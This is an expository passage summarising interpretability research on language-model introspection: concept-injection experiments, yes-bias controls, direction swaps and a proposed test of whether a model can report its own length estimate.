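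Some reports of inserted concepts may reflect only a tendency to say yes. Lindsey inserted concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original prompt and found signs of the tendency in Qwen. At one layer and strength where Qwen often reported inserted concepts, it also answered yes 29 percent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported inserted concepts more often than it gave either of these answers, so a bias towards yes explains only part of the effect at that setting. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself.

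*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used swaps to test whether a single direction explains which inserted concepts Gemma detects. The researchers divided 500 concepts into those that Gemma often detected and those it seldom did, and took the difference between the two groups' means as the direction. When they gave an often-detected concept the value of a seldom-detected one along this direction, the detection rate fell from 66.1 to 39.0 percent. When they kept the concept's original value along the direction and swapped everything else, the rate fell to 44.4 percent. Detection therefore depends on more than one direction. The swaps altered inserted concepts, so they don't show how the model treats activations that arise naturally.

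Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether models can distinguish a change to their activations from an unusual prompt. They added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. When the only choices were an inserted thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an inserted thought in this condition too. When the researchers added manipulation of the text as a third choice, Llama did about as well as chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Both results fit a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues note that the results don't prove the models can't introspect.

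Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to how a model might ordinarily use an internal state. Lindsey put the unrelated word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. This is evidence that the model uses its earlier activations to judge its own output, although a simple check of whether the word fits those activations could produce the same behaviour.

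Tests that don't change the activations have produced weaker evidence. In one earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into groups by where a model's activations fell along a direction, and the model learned from examples to predict the groups. Singh and colleagues found that a classifier given only the starting vectors of the words did as well as the model or better. When they used a direction fitted to random labels, which had no link to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common group. The model could therefore have succeeded in the original test by reading the sentences, without access to its own activations.

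Researchers could combine these methods to test whether a model can report its own estimate. They could use the direction from Merzouk and colleagues to shift the model's estimate of its answer's length, then ask the model how long the answer will be before it writes anything. If the reported length followed this shift, but did not respond to random directions of equal size or to a direction that only makes the model name larger numbers, the report would depend on the estimate.
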